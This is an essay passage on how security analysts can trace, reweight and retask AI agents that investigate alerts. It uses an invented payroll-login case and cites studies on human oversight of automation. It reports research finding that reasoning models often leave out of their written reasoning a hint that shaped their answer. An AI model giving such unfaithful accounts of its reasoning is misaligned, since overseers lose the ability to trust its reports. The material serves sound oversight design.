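A record's age is part of its provenance, so a SOC can hardly leave it out. An interface could relate that age to the event the analyst is investigating. For example, "Address table read at 08:05, six hours after the login" is easier to use than "6 hours".

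#### Replications and reviews

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a replication of Mercado's experiment that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five of the early studies for Australia's defence ministry. She concluded that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, that further information sometimes reduced it, and that the results on trust were inconsistent. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display included reasons, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

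The National Academies committee cites a later review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy when people lose track of what an automated system is doing. The committee also found mixed results on workload and noted that the studies differed widely in the information they displayed. The evidence that transparency improves performance is therefore fairly good, at least for a short statement of reasons, but its effects on trust and workload are inconsistent.

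This evidence supports only part of what drill-down is supposed to do. In the experiments by Mercado and by Wright, participants caught the agent's errors by comparing its advice with information from elsewhere, such as a message from command that a road was clear. A planner who knows that engineers have patched a server can catch an error in the same way if the agent states that its conclusion depends on the vulnerability they fixed. These experiments did not require participants to open a record and discover that the agent had misread it.

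### One finding, six layers

In a hypothetical case, a payroll clerk's account logs in to the payroll server at 02:14 and copies 3,000 files. By 08:10 the junior analyst agent has drafted a finding that an intruder on a warehouse laptop, L-207, is using the clerk's stolen password. The agent recommends disconnecting the laptop and resetting the password.

| Layer | In this case | Question it answers | What could be false |
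|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Disconnect L-207 and reset the password | What should we do? | The finding is right but the action is wrong, for example because it stops the morning's deliveries or alerts the intruder too early |
| Verdict | Malicious: someone stole the password | What happened? | A harmless explanation fits equally well, such as the clerk borrowing a colleague's laptop |
| Inference | The clerk never works at night and never uses L-207, so someone else logged in | Why does the evidence support the verdict? | "Never" rests on two weeks of logs that don't include the end of the month, when payroll staff work late |
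| Record | A login from the internal address 10.4.7.22, and a table entry linking that address to L-207 | What did the systems record? | The agent misquoted an entry, or took it from an account with a similar name |
| Query | "Which device has 10.4.7.22?", run at 08:05 | How did the agent find the record, and where did it look? | It searched the wrong system or period, or a row limit cut off the answer |
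| Raw source | The log of the server that assigns addresses to devices | Can we rely on the system that made the record? | Its clock is wrong, logging was off, or an intruder changed the entries |

The mistake in this case is in the agent's query, which looked up the device that had the address at 08:05 instead of at 02:14. Devices on an office network often share a pool of addresses, so one address can belong to different machines on the same day. The raw log shows that this address belonged to the clerk's own laptop until 07:40 and passed to L-207 only afterwards.

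The senior analyst can now see that most of the finding is unsupported. The clerk's account logged in from the clerk's own machine at an unusual hour, which could be theft or somebody finishing the payroll. The recommendation would have disconnected the wrong laptop, and the verdict should change to "uncertain" until someone has spoken to the clerk.

Everything above the query looks sound. The table entry exists, the agent quoted it correctly, and the inference would be reasonable if L-207 had made the login. An analyst who clicked on the citation and found the entry would probably feel reassured. A SOC should let software confirm that a cited record exists and that the agent quoted it accurately, but those checks don't show whether the record supports the claim. To judge that here, the analyst needs to know when the agent ran the query and what period the answer covers.

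The provenance for each claim should include the system searched, the exact query, when it ran, the period it covered and the number of records it returned. It should also include a copy of those records, because many systems overwrite their logs after weeks or months, and a commander may ask about the claim after that.

Analysts don't have to work down from the top. In this case, the most useful place to start is the link between the address and the laptop, because it is the one fact that would change the verdict if it were false. An analyst who has done these lookups by hand would know that such links go out of date.

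### The tool record and the model's own account

An interface can show two different things as "how the agent reached this finding": the tool record and the model's own account of its reasoning. Ordinary software writes the tool record, which lists the queries that ran, their times and their results, and an analyst can check it by running a query again. The model generates the account of its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its answer.

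In the payroll case, the AI's account might say, "I confirmed that the address belonged to L-207 at the time of the login," but the tool record would show that the query didn't specify a time. If the interface displayed only the AI's account, the analyst would have no reason to look further.

Older systems had less of this problem because their explanations showed the actual computation. According to the National Academies committee, early expert systems such as MYCIN explained a conclusion by listing the chain of rules they had applied. Wang and colleagues' 2022 program similarly displayed the distance it had used to rank each attacker group. Holder and Wang wrote their requirements with methods like these in mind. A language model can satisfy the wording of those requirements without meeting their purpose, because it can produce a fluent reason for selecting a record even if that reason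 had nothing to do with the selection.

Researchers call a model's account of its reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The unfaithful accounts were also longer on average, so a detailed account can still be unfaithful.

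Alerts in a SOC often carry similar influences, such as a severity label or an old note that this machine "always does this". If the note pushed the model towards a benign verdict, the model's written account might still discuss only the login times.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported more favourable results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could exploit a hint only by working through several steps, its written reasoning almost always revealed the hint. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it generally has to write out a complicated calculation to complete it. The reasoning an agent writes while planning a long search may therefore be fairly informative. I expect a one-paragraph justification that it writes after reaching a verdict to be less so.

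 Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may differ for current ones.

The tool record shows what the agent retrieved, which sets an outer limit on the log evidence that could have influenced the verdict, but it doesn't show which log records mattered. In the Norwegian system, for example, the call that gives the verdict receives only a summary, so the agent can retrieve a log record that never reaches that call. One way to test whether a log record mattered is to remove it and rerun the analysis, which is a form of reweighting.

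A sensible interface would put the tool record beneath each claim and label the model's account as the model's own description. The label matters because, according to studies cited by the National Academies committee, explanations can lead people to rely too heavily on a system even when the explanations contain no meaningful new information.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Following every claim to its raw source would catch many errors, but it could also take as long as the original investigation. The time an agent saves on each alert is roughly:

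time saved = M − C − (p × M)

Here M is the time the analyst would need to investigate alone, C is the time to check the agent's draft, and p is the share of drafts the analyst has to redo from the beginning. Suppose an investigation takes 20 minutes and one draft in ten needs redoing. If the check takes five minutes, the agent saves an average of 13 minutes per alert. If the draft contains nine claims and each takes two minutes to trace, the check takes 18 minutes and the agent saves no time on average.

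Most of the experiments on transparency found no increase in workload, but their displays consisted of icons, charts and short messages. A message such as "dense fog ahead" takes far less time to read than a log, so these experiments provide little evidence about the work of tracing a finding to its evidence in logs.

Some claims take much less work to check than to discover. An agent may need forty searches to find one suspicious login, but the analyst can confirm it in seconds by opening the record. A screenshot of the source page can make this even quicker. Claims that something is absent don't have this advantage. To check that nobody else used the clerk's password that night, the analyst has to examine the scope of the search and may have to repeat it. Benign verdicts depend heavily on such claims, so checking the dismissals that most need it often takes the most work.

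The time available also varies. A military planner with a year to prepare can trace an important finding to its source and question the people who wrote the incident reports, but a tier 1 analyst with a queue of alerts can't. The National Academies committee similarly says that people under time pressure depend on what they can see at a glance on the display, and can absorb longer explanations only before a decision is due or after the event. This suggests that a SOC should use the first screen for the one or two facts that would change the verdict, with their queries and times, and leave the rest of the trail for serious cases and later reviews.

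Checking findings preserves some of the practice that analysts would otherwise lose to an agent. Hepenstal and colleagues argue from their interviews that analysts learn what normal activity looks like by reading reports regularly. They didn't measure this effect, but the payroll case shows why it is plausible, since an analyst who had never looked up an address by hand might not think to ask when the agent had looked it up. A SOC could have its analysts trace a few findings to the raw logs each week, including findings that nobody doubts, and count the time as training.

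## Reweighting: changing how much each piece of evidence counts

Checking a finding against its records can expose an outright mistake, as in the payroll case. Sometimes every record is accurate, but the senior analyst knows something that isn't in the databases and can tell that the agent has given one record too much weight. The analyst then needs a way to change that weight and see whether the conclusion still holds.

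### What an analyst may need to change

The experts who reviewed the 2021 mock-ups asked for control over most of the assumptions in this table. The examples are invented.

| Assumption | What the agent assumed | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | An incident report is accurate | Its writer never finished the investigation |
| Similar systems | A mail server elsewhere is comparable because it runs the same operating system | That server faces the internet and this one doesn't |
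| Network map | The mail server connects directly to the supply database | Engineers put a firewall between them in the spring |
| Patches | A vulnerability is open | The network owner patched it last month |
| Harmless patterns | A burst of logins every night is suspicious | The backup program causes it |
| Prior probabilities | All known groups are equally likely to attack | One group has been attacking supply bases all year |

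Some of these are corrections of fact. If the map is wrong, the software has to update every conclusion that relied on the map, and the agent may need to search again. Others are matters of degree, such as how far to trust an unfinished report.

A patch makes a future attack through that vulnerability much less likely, so the agent should move that attack down its list. But the patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier, so the old incidents should still count as evidence about who may be on the network. An interface with a single "ignore this vulnerability" button would treat the future attack and the old incidents the same way, and so get one of them wrong.

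### Bayes' rule with two suspects

Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to the weight of a piece of evidence. With two suspected groups, A and B, it says:

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × the likelihood ratio of each observation

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the observation if A is the attacker, divided by the chance of seeing it if B is. A ratio above 1 favours A, below 1 favours B, and equal to 1 favours neither.

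Suppose that the two groups start out equally likely, so the odds are 1, and that the agent has three observations.

| Observation | Chance if A | Chance if B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phishing email carried a password-protected archive | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| An incident report says the intruder used a certain remote-control tool | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| The intruder was active mainly at night | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

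The odds of A become 1 × 3 × 5 × 0.5 = 7.5. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of A is 7.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 88%.

The senior analyst distrusts the tool report because its writer never finished the investigation. The analyst can give it less weight by raising its likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.2, the ratio of 5 shrinks to 1.38, the odds of A fall to 2.07, and the probability of A falls to 67%. A power of 0 makes the ratio 1, which has the same effect as removing the report and leaves the probability of A at 60%.

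Statisticians use the same device when they suspect their model of some data is wrong, as Holmes and Walker (2017) explain in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) describes the power as a dial that controls how much the less trustworthy data count.

#### Choosing the power

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what power to use. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends choosing it by an outside criterion, such as how well the results predict test data. A SOC could do this by comparing a source's old reports with the findings of later full investigations. Without such a comparison, the 0.2 is a personal judgement, and the screen should label it as one.

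Intelligence analysts already grade their sources. The Admiralty Code, widely used in defence and security since the 1940s, rates the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of the information (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). Analysts can use these grades to decide which reports should count for less, but the grades don't correspond to specific numerical weights. Software can also reduce the weight of evidence automatically. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed system for recognising the same attacker across several campaigns, gives evidence less weight as it ages.

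A power of 0.2 does not mean that the report has a 20% chance of being right. An analyst who thinks in such chances can put them into the calculation directly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the writer really identified the tool, and that a writer who was guessing would have named this tool 30% of the time, whoever the attacker was. The ratio is then:

(0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30%) ÷ (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%) = 36% ÷ 24% = 1.5

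This puts A at 69%. The method requires more numbers than the dial does, but a colleague can argue with each of them.

The dial also can't change which hypothesis a piece of evidence favours. If the analyst suspects that B used A's favourite tool to frame A, the report might favour B, in which case the analyst has to enter a new ratio below 1.

### How strong the ratios can be

A ratio of 5 is high for most techniques. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, found that only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had any technique that no other listed group used. By contrast, 79 groups got their victims to open a malicious file, so seeing that technique does little to distinguish one suspect from another. ATT&CK also lists which techniques a group has used without saying how often, so percentages like those in the example must come from another source.

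Software is more distinctive. In ATT&CK, 73% of groups had at least one program unique to them. In Malpedia, a catalogue of 800 groups, the figure was 24%. Saha and colleagues attribute the lower figure to reports that concentrate on famous groups and leave thin profiles for the rest. When they combined both catalogues and added vulnerabilities and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups still had nothing unique to them.

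A missing entry may therefore mean only that nobody has reported the behaviour. If the agent gives B a zero chance of using the tool because the catalogue doesn't mention it, the ratio becomes infinite, and no later evidence can make B a candidate again. A minimum chance of, say, 5% would prevent this.

The 88% also depends on the assumption that the attacker is either A or B. If a third group was equally likely at the start and fits the evidence as well as A does, the probability of A drops to 47%. Changing the three weights would not reveal this, so the analyst needs to be able to add a suspect as well as reweight the evidence against the existing ones.

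### When two reports share a source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent once we know who the attacker is. If we knew it was A, learning about the archive should not change our estimate of whether A also used the tool. Independence fails if the archive and the tool come in the same attack kit, because whoever bought the kit would show both signs.

The most dangerous case is a report that repeats another. Suppose a second incident report also mentions the remote-control tool. If the agent treats it as new evidence with a ratio of 5, the odds rise from 7.5 to 37.5 and the probability of A rises to 97%. But if its writer copied the claim from the first report, the probability should stay at 88%. The analyst can delete the copy or, equivalently, raise each report's ratio to the power of 0.5, since √5 × √5 = 5. If the two reports overlap only partly, the power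 should be between 0.5 and 1.

Naive Bayes, the most accurate method in the 2022 simulation, applies this same multiplication to a longer list of techniques. It assumes independence, which suited the simulation's random noise. Real incident reports quote each other, so I expect naive Bayes to be overconfident on them.

Language models are prone to the same double counting. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), four small models read 160 words of evidence from one document, presented as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the evidence into four records raised the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that preference by 9 to 32 points.

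An agent that retrieves four tickets quoting one vendor's warning may overrate the warning because it appears in the database four times. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model reads them. They also prove that text alone can't always reveal the right groups, since two independent reports can read exactly like an original and its copy. The grouping has to be based on provenance, and a senior analyst who knows which agencies copy from which can correct it.

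### What-if analysis

A what-if analysis makes a temporary change to see what would follow if it were true. Before finding out whether engineers patched the server, a planner can ask what would follow if they had, then decide whether the answer matters enough to call and check.

For groups A and B, the software could run these variations in a fraction of a second:

| Change | Odds of A | Probability of A |
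|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 88% |
| Leave out the archive | 2.5 | 71% |
| Leave out the tool report | 1.5 | 60% |
| Leave out the night-time activity | 15 | 94% |
| Leave out the archive and the tool report | 0.5 | 33% |
| Start with B four times as likely as A | 1.9 | 65% |

A remains the likelier suspect whichever single observation the analyst drops. If the team only needs to know which group to prepare for first, the analyst doesn't need to settle the argument about the tool report. But suppose the commander will move staff to defend against A only if A is at least 75% likely. That requires odds of at least 3 to 1, so the tool report would need a ratio of at least 2. It is then worth finding out how the report's writer identified the tool.

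Intelligence analysts were reweighting evidence long before language models. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter by Richards Heuer of the CIA, tells analysts to check how much a conclusion depends on a few critical items and to consider what happens if those items are wrong or misleading. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, from the same book, allows assumptions if the analyst states them and tests how much the conclusion depends on them.

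### Telling a language model to discount a report

If an agent reaches its verdict by having a language model read the evidence, the analyst has no likelihood ratio to change. The analyst can type "treat the tool report with caution", and the next draft will probably mention caution, but that doesn't show that the verdict changed, or changed by a sensible amount.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how models respond to such warnings. They gave small models four-choice questions along with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy, and compared the effect with Bayes' rule. They measured it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the log-odds of the hinted answer should change by:

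ln(3r ÷ (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy the predictor is guessing, so its hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against the hinted answer. Yet both models that Guo and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

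When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the models still moved towards it by about 0.44 on average, enough to take an answer from 50% to 61%. Explicit warnings not to trust a retrieved passage reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. When a hint said an answer was wrong, the models moved away from that answer, as they should. An analyst who knows that a claim is false may therefore do better to say so than to call its source unreliable.

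These models are far smaller than the ones a SOC would probably use. Size may help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will discount an unreliable source properly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how models treated a rate reported by a reliable or an unreliable source, and whether they dropped it as contrary evidence came in. Qwen3-32B discounted the unreliable source from the start and dropped its claim faster. Gemma-3-27B initially gave both sources full weight. Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the unreliable source nor dropped its claim.

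The analyst therefore has to test whether an instruction worked, by running the verdict step under three conditions:

1. with the report and no instruction about it;
2. with the report and the instruction to discount it;
3. without the report.

The other records must stay the same in every condition, because otherwise a different search could cause the change. Each run should start in a new session, and the third condition must also leave out any summary that quotes the report. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, each condition needs many runs.

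Suppose the agent answers "group A" in 90% of runs with the report, 80% with the instruction, and 40% without the report. In log-odds these are 2.20, 1.39 and −0.41, and the instruction's effect is:

effective power = (1.39 + 0.41) ÷ (2.20 + 0.41) = 0.69

The analyst may have wanted something like 0.2 and got about 0.7. In the example with groups A and B, the same formula returns exactly 0.2. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures influence similarly. It varies only one source's message and records how far a model's estimate lies from the average of the other sources, in the direction of that source.

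At AIDA's 11 cents per investigation, three hundred runs would cost $33, and rerunning only the verdict step should be cheaper. This is affordable for a finding that will reach a commander but too expensive for every alert. For routine work, removing a doubtful record is simpler than asking the model to discount it. A designer could also have the model extract the observations and propose a ratio for each, then have ordinary software multiply the ratios. The ratios might be poor, but the analyst could see and change them.

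### Do what-if controls help analysts?

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four per explanation style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

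In the what-if style, participants read, for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some of these screens had sliders for changing such details and seeing how the AI's decision changed.

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
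| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What-if statements and sliders | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants were more accurate with the what-if style than with reasons or a confidence bar alone, but they found it the most tiring. A confidence bar with optional reasons was at least as accurate and took less effort, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. For alerts that take twenty seconds, this favors leaving the sliders off the first screen.

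Every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show how much better any style was than no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong, where reweighting should matter most. The combined style had the highest trust score, but that score came from a questionnaire and doesn't show whether participants trusted the AI on the right alerts. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary because the sample was small.

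### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

An agent can also list the evidence for and against each possible explanation and let the human decide between them. For the payroll login, it might list the 02:14 login and the 3,000 copied files as evidence of a stolen password, and the use of the clerk's own laptop as evidence against it. The laptop would support the explanation that the clerk was finishing the payroll, while the two weeks without a night login would count against it. The copied files might fit both explanations, if payroll work involves copying files. Heuer's chapter calls evidence that separates the explanations diagnostic, and advises analysts to delete the rest, which in Bayesian terms has a likelihood ratio of 1.

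The agent gives no verdict, which should make it harder for an analyst to defer to the agent without thinking. But the agent still chooses which evidence to list and on which side.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested ContextBuddy, a tool that presents evidence this way. It learned from simulated analysts which measurements of network traffic to look at for a given alert. For each possible class of activity, such as password guessing or normal traffic, it shows how strongly each measurement counts for or against that class, but it doesn't recommend one.

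Of the 13 people in the user study, 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four alerts in each of three conditions. Two of the four were easy, and the other two were alerts that the tool's underlying classifier had misclassified, one a false alarm and the other a missed attack.

| Condition | Correct, of 52 | False alarms recognised, of 13 | Missed attacks recognised, of 13 | Seconds per alert |
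|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 34 | 0 | 11 | 187 |
| Only those ContextBuddy selected | 45 | 7 | 12 | 142 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, which participants could change | 34 | 0 | 8 | 183 |

Participants got 11 more alerts right with the tool's selection, and 7 of the 11 were false alarms. They saw the for-and-against explanations in all three conditions, so the gain came from having fewer measurements to look at. The study doesn't test whether withholding a recommendation helps.

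The last condition comes closest to reweighting, and it eliminated the whole gain. When the full set of measurements and the selected set supported different conclusions, some participants followed the tool and others followed their own reading. This condition always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the result. Novices also have no good reason to prefer one measurement to another, and the case for reweighting depends on the senior analyst's knowledge. Singh and colleagues plan to repeat the study with professional analysts.

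### Steering towards a preferred answer

An expert can still want a particular answer. Suppose the senior analyst's team has already prepared a defence against group B. The analyst gives the tool report a power of 0.2 because its writer never finished the investigation, and gives the archive 0.2 because nobody has confirmed it. Both reasons sound reasonable, but the odds of A fall to 0.86, a probability of 46%, and B becomes the leading suspect. The result looks more objective than a hunch because a calculation produced it.

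A better safeguard than taking the controls away is to record every change with its author, time and reason, and to show the conclusion before and after it. In this case a reviewer would see that two changes both lowered A, taking it from 88% to 46%. Without the controls, analysts couldn't correct the agent's own weights, which may be wrong, and they could still override the verdict, which leaves less of a trace.

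The reviewer could then apply the analyst's reasons to the rest of the evidence. If nobody has confirmed the night-time activity either, it should also get a power of 0.2. The probability of A then returns to 60%, and A leads again. Software could make this check routine by attaching a discount to a reason, such as "unconfirmed", and applying it to every record that the reason fits. It could also hide the new result until the analyst enters the reason, which would make it harder to keep trying weights until the answer looks right.

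Rajhans similarly recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, but didn't test whether doing so changes what analysts do. A log records the reason the analyst gave, which may not be the real one, and it deters nobody if no one reads it. A SOC could have a second analyst review only the changes that reverse a verdict or move it across the commander's threshold for action. It should also give lasting changes an expiry date, particularly patterns marked as harmless, so that they don't accumulate as the exclusions in SigmaHQ did.

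## Retasking: sending the agent back with new questions

New weights can't help when nobody has retrieved the deciding record. In the payroll case, the senior analyst has established that the 02:14 login came from the clerk's own laptop. Either the clerk was finishing the payroll or somebody else was controlling the machine. The records in the finding fit both explanations, so the analyst has to send the agent back for more records.

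### What the agent should keep and what it should drop

A request for more work can take several forms, and each makes a different part of the first run obsolete.

| Form of retasking | What the agent receives | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing source | The source, the period and the question it should answer | All records so far | Conclusions that relied on the gap, such as "the clerk never works at night" |
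| Widen the search | New limits, such as six months of logs instead of two weeks | All records, with the limits of the old search | Any claim that something is absent beyond those old limits |
| Supply local knowledge | A fact, with the name of the person who supplied it | The records | Every inference that assumed the opposite |
| Test a rival explanation in a branch | A copy of the records and the rival explanation | New records, which join the main investigation | The old verdict during the test, and the branch's assumption afterwards |
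| Restart under different instructions | The original alert and the new instructions | Nothing in view; the software stores the old run for comparison | The old summary, reasoning and verdict |
| Change the standing instructions | A rule for all later work, with an owner and an expiry date | Past findings, marked with the instructions then in force | The old rule, in new cases |

In most of these cases the records are still usable, but the conclusions drawn from them are not. A new question doesn't change what the address log recorded at 02:14, but it can make a verdict based on that log irrelevant.

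Language models don't always switch to a new question when given one partway through a task. In *SteerSearch*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) interrupted small search agents with new questions mid-search. In one example, the agent had to find out which team Louis Dunbar played for (the Harlem Globetrotters) and then how many countries that team had played in. A common failure was to retrieve the evidence for the new question but answer the old one.

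An agent built on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.9% correct on four sets of questions when it received each question whole, but 11.1% when the same problem arrived as a series of interruptions. The newer Qwen3-4B fell only from 41.5% to 36.6%. The averages for whole questions are calculated from the published scores. Thakur and colleagues then trained the models on interrupted searches, deleting any premature answer to an earlier question but keeping the evidence. Scores on interrupted problems rose to 31.3% and 44.6%. The training also varied the timing of the interruptions, so the deletions may not explain the whole gain. But a SOC can easily copy the idea by giving the agent the records without the old verdict.

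The analyst also has to decide how much of the investigation to reopen. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, had a language model repair 1,150 damaged plans by following written instructions. When they ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems, 84% of the answers were right if the model had rewritten the whole plan, compared with 54.5% if it had seen and rewritten only the selected part.

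Most of that gap came from repairs that changed the plan's structure. When the plan needed an extra step, full rewrites scored 86% and partial rewrites scored 12.8%. When one step only needed new wording, partial rewrites did slightly better, at 90% against 86%. Partial rewrites left all other steps unchanged, while full rewrites altered up to about 3% of them. An analyst who corrects the time on one query can therefore probably confine the agent to that query, but one who adds a new source should let it see the whole investigation.

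Instructions also differ in how long they last. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses an automated supervisor whose notes disappear after the agent's next action. Each note must name the exact search to run, the evidence to reread or the correction to make. A bad standing instruction can do more harm than a bad note because it affects every later case instead of one step. "The clerk works late at the end of the month" is useful information about this login, but as a permanent rule it could hide a theft on the last night of any month.

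Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in their commentary *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that changes to prompts, memory or tools can make an agent behave differently from one task to the next, sometimes without its users' knowledge. A SOC should number the versions of its standing instructions and store the version number with each finding. Before adopting a new version, it should rerun some old cases, including known attacks, to see whether any verdicts change.

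### Goals, methods and constraints

A senior analyst can tell the agent what to find out, how to look for it, or what it must not do. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people supervise automation, proposed an interface that worked like a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play by name and leave the details to the players, or change part of the play and give one player an exact route. They wanted operators to have the same choice with machines. Specifying less reduces the operator's work but makes the machine's behavior harder to predict.

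In the payroll case, a goal might be "Find out who was using the clerk's laptop at 02:14." A method would be "Read the laptop's login log, then the building's badge records." A constraint would be "Don't lock the account, and don't open the payroll files." An agent given only the goal might find a useful source that the analyst hadn't thought of. If it were given only the method and the login log were missing, it would have no basis for choosing a substitute.

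A military order usually states the commander's intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan breaks down. For intelligence work, the staff list what the commander needs to know to make a decision. They break each requirement into specific things that collectors can look for, and may add the latest time an answer would still be useful. A human subordinate also knows from training which actions the commander would never accept. The senior analyst can't assume that an agent knows this, and so has to write those limits into the order.

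People who direct agents seem to prefer telling them how to do the work. He and colleagues also watched 13 staff at an industrial research laboratory correct faulty plans, and 169 of their 178 written messages told the system what to change. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the system. Participants regarded a full rewrite by the model as easy but risky, like "rolling a dice", and editing by hand as laborious but safe. Miller and Parasuraman described a similar trade-off.

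Intelligence analysts disagreed about how much control they wanted even before today's agents were available. Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, interviewed ten analysts with government and military experience while designing a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. Four wanted substantial control over everything from the choice of sources to the report's narrative. The other six preferred a hands-off role, which they compared to reviewing a junior colleague's work, because situation reports follow well-established procedures. That reason is weaker for a disputed intrusion, where the analyst may not know which procedure fits until the evidence comes in.

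Gangi Reddy and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the report's strategic questions, which a senior analyst traditionally sets. Evaluators judged that at least 82% of a sample of 125 questions had some strategic value. But a question can have strategic value and still be irrelevant to a particular commander's decision, and the senior analyst is the person who knows what that decision is.

### "Look again" and a better order

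Suppose the senior analyst reads the corrected payroll finding and types "Look again." That instruction doesn't specify whether the analyst doubts the address, the verdict or the recommendation. The agent may repeat its old searches, or reread the same records and change its answer for no good reason, as the self-reviewing agents in ALERT-BENCH often did.

A more useful order would be:

> Test whether the clerk was finishing the payroll or someone else was controlling the clerk's laptop. Treat the link between 10.4.7.22 and that laptop as established. For 18:00 to 08:00, check the building's badge records, the laptop's log of logins and remote connections, and the firewall's record of outgoing data. Check whether the same account copied files on the last three month-end nights. Change the verdict to malicious if you find a remote connection at 02:14 that the IT department can't account for,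 or if payroll files left the network. Change it to benign only if the clerk was in the building, someone unlocked the laptop at its keyboard, there was no remote connection, and no payroll files left the network. Otherwise leave it as uncertain. Stop after ten queries or at 09:30, and list any source you couldn't read.

The order names two hypotheses, and each predicts different evidence in the sources. It also states in advance what would change the verdict, so neither the agent nor the analyst can adjust the standard after seeing the results. The month-end check fills the gap in the first finding, which relied on two weeks of logs.

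Suppose the badge records show the clerk entering at 21:50 and leaving at 03:05. The firewall shows no large transfer, and the account copied similar numbers of files on all three earlier month-end nights. But the agent can't read the laptop's log, because the laptop left the network at 07:40. An agent told only to "look again" might find the badge record and call the login benign. An agent given the precise order would keep the verdict uncertain, since an intruder could have controlled the laptop remotely while the clerk was in the building. It would also report that the laptop's log is missing and that the analyst can try again as soon as the laptop reconnects.

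The analyst can call the clerk in the meantime. The answer should go into the record as the clerk's statement, because the clerk may be mistaken or may be the thief.

Writing this order takes several minutes, which is too long for routine alerts. A SOC could save its best orders as templates for common situations, such as a login at an unusual hour, and have the analyst fill in the names and times. The templates would form something like Miller and Parasuraman's playbook.

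### Plans that the analyst can edit

An agent can show its plan before it starts, so the analyst can correct the search without waiting for a wrong answer. In Feng, Pu and colleagues' *Cocoa* (2024), the plan appears as a list of steps in a document. The user can edit, add or delete steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and run them one at a time or all together. If an early step goes wrong, the user can correct its output before later steps use it.

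Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on questions from their own projects, and also used an ordinary chat window with the same agent. Across 86 completed steps, they edited 28 (32.6%), reassigned 15 and added 12. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it towards something helpful, compared with 3 for chat, but didn't rate its results as significantly more useful. They spent 34% of the Cocoa session passively inspecting output, compared with 54% of the chat session, and spent a larger share correcting it.

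In the laboratory, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions and close reading. A SOC that tests an agent for an afternoon may therefore misjudge how its analysts will eventually divide the work.

Steering an agent better doesn't guarantee better results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people recruited online to use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and choosing a travel itinerary. Some could edit the agent's plan before execution, some could intervene during execution, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

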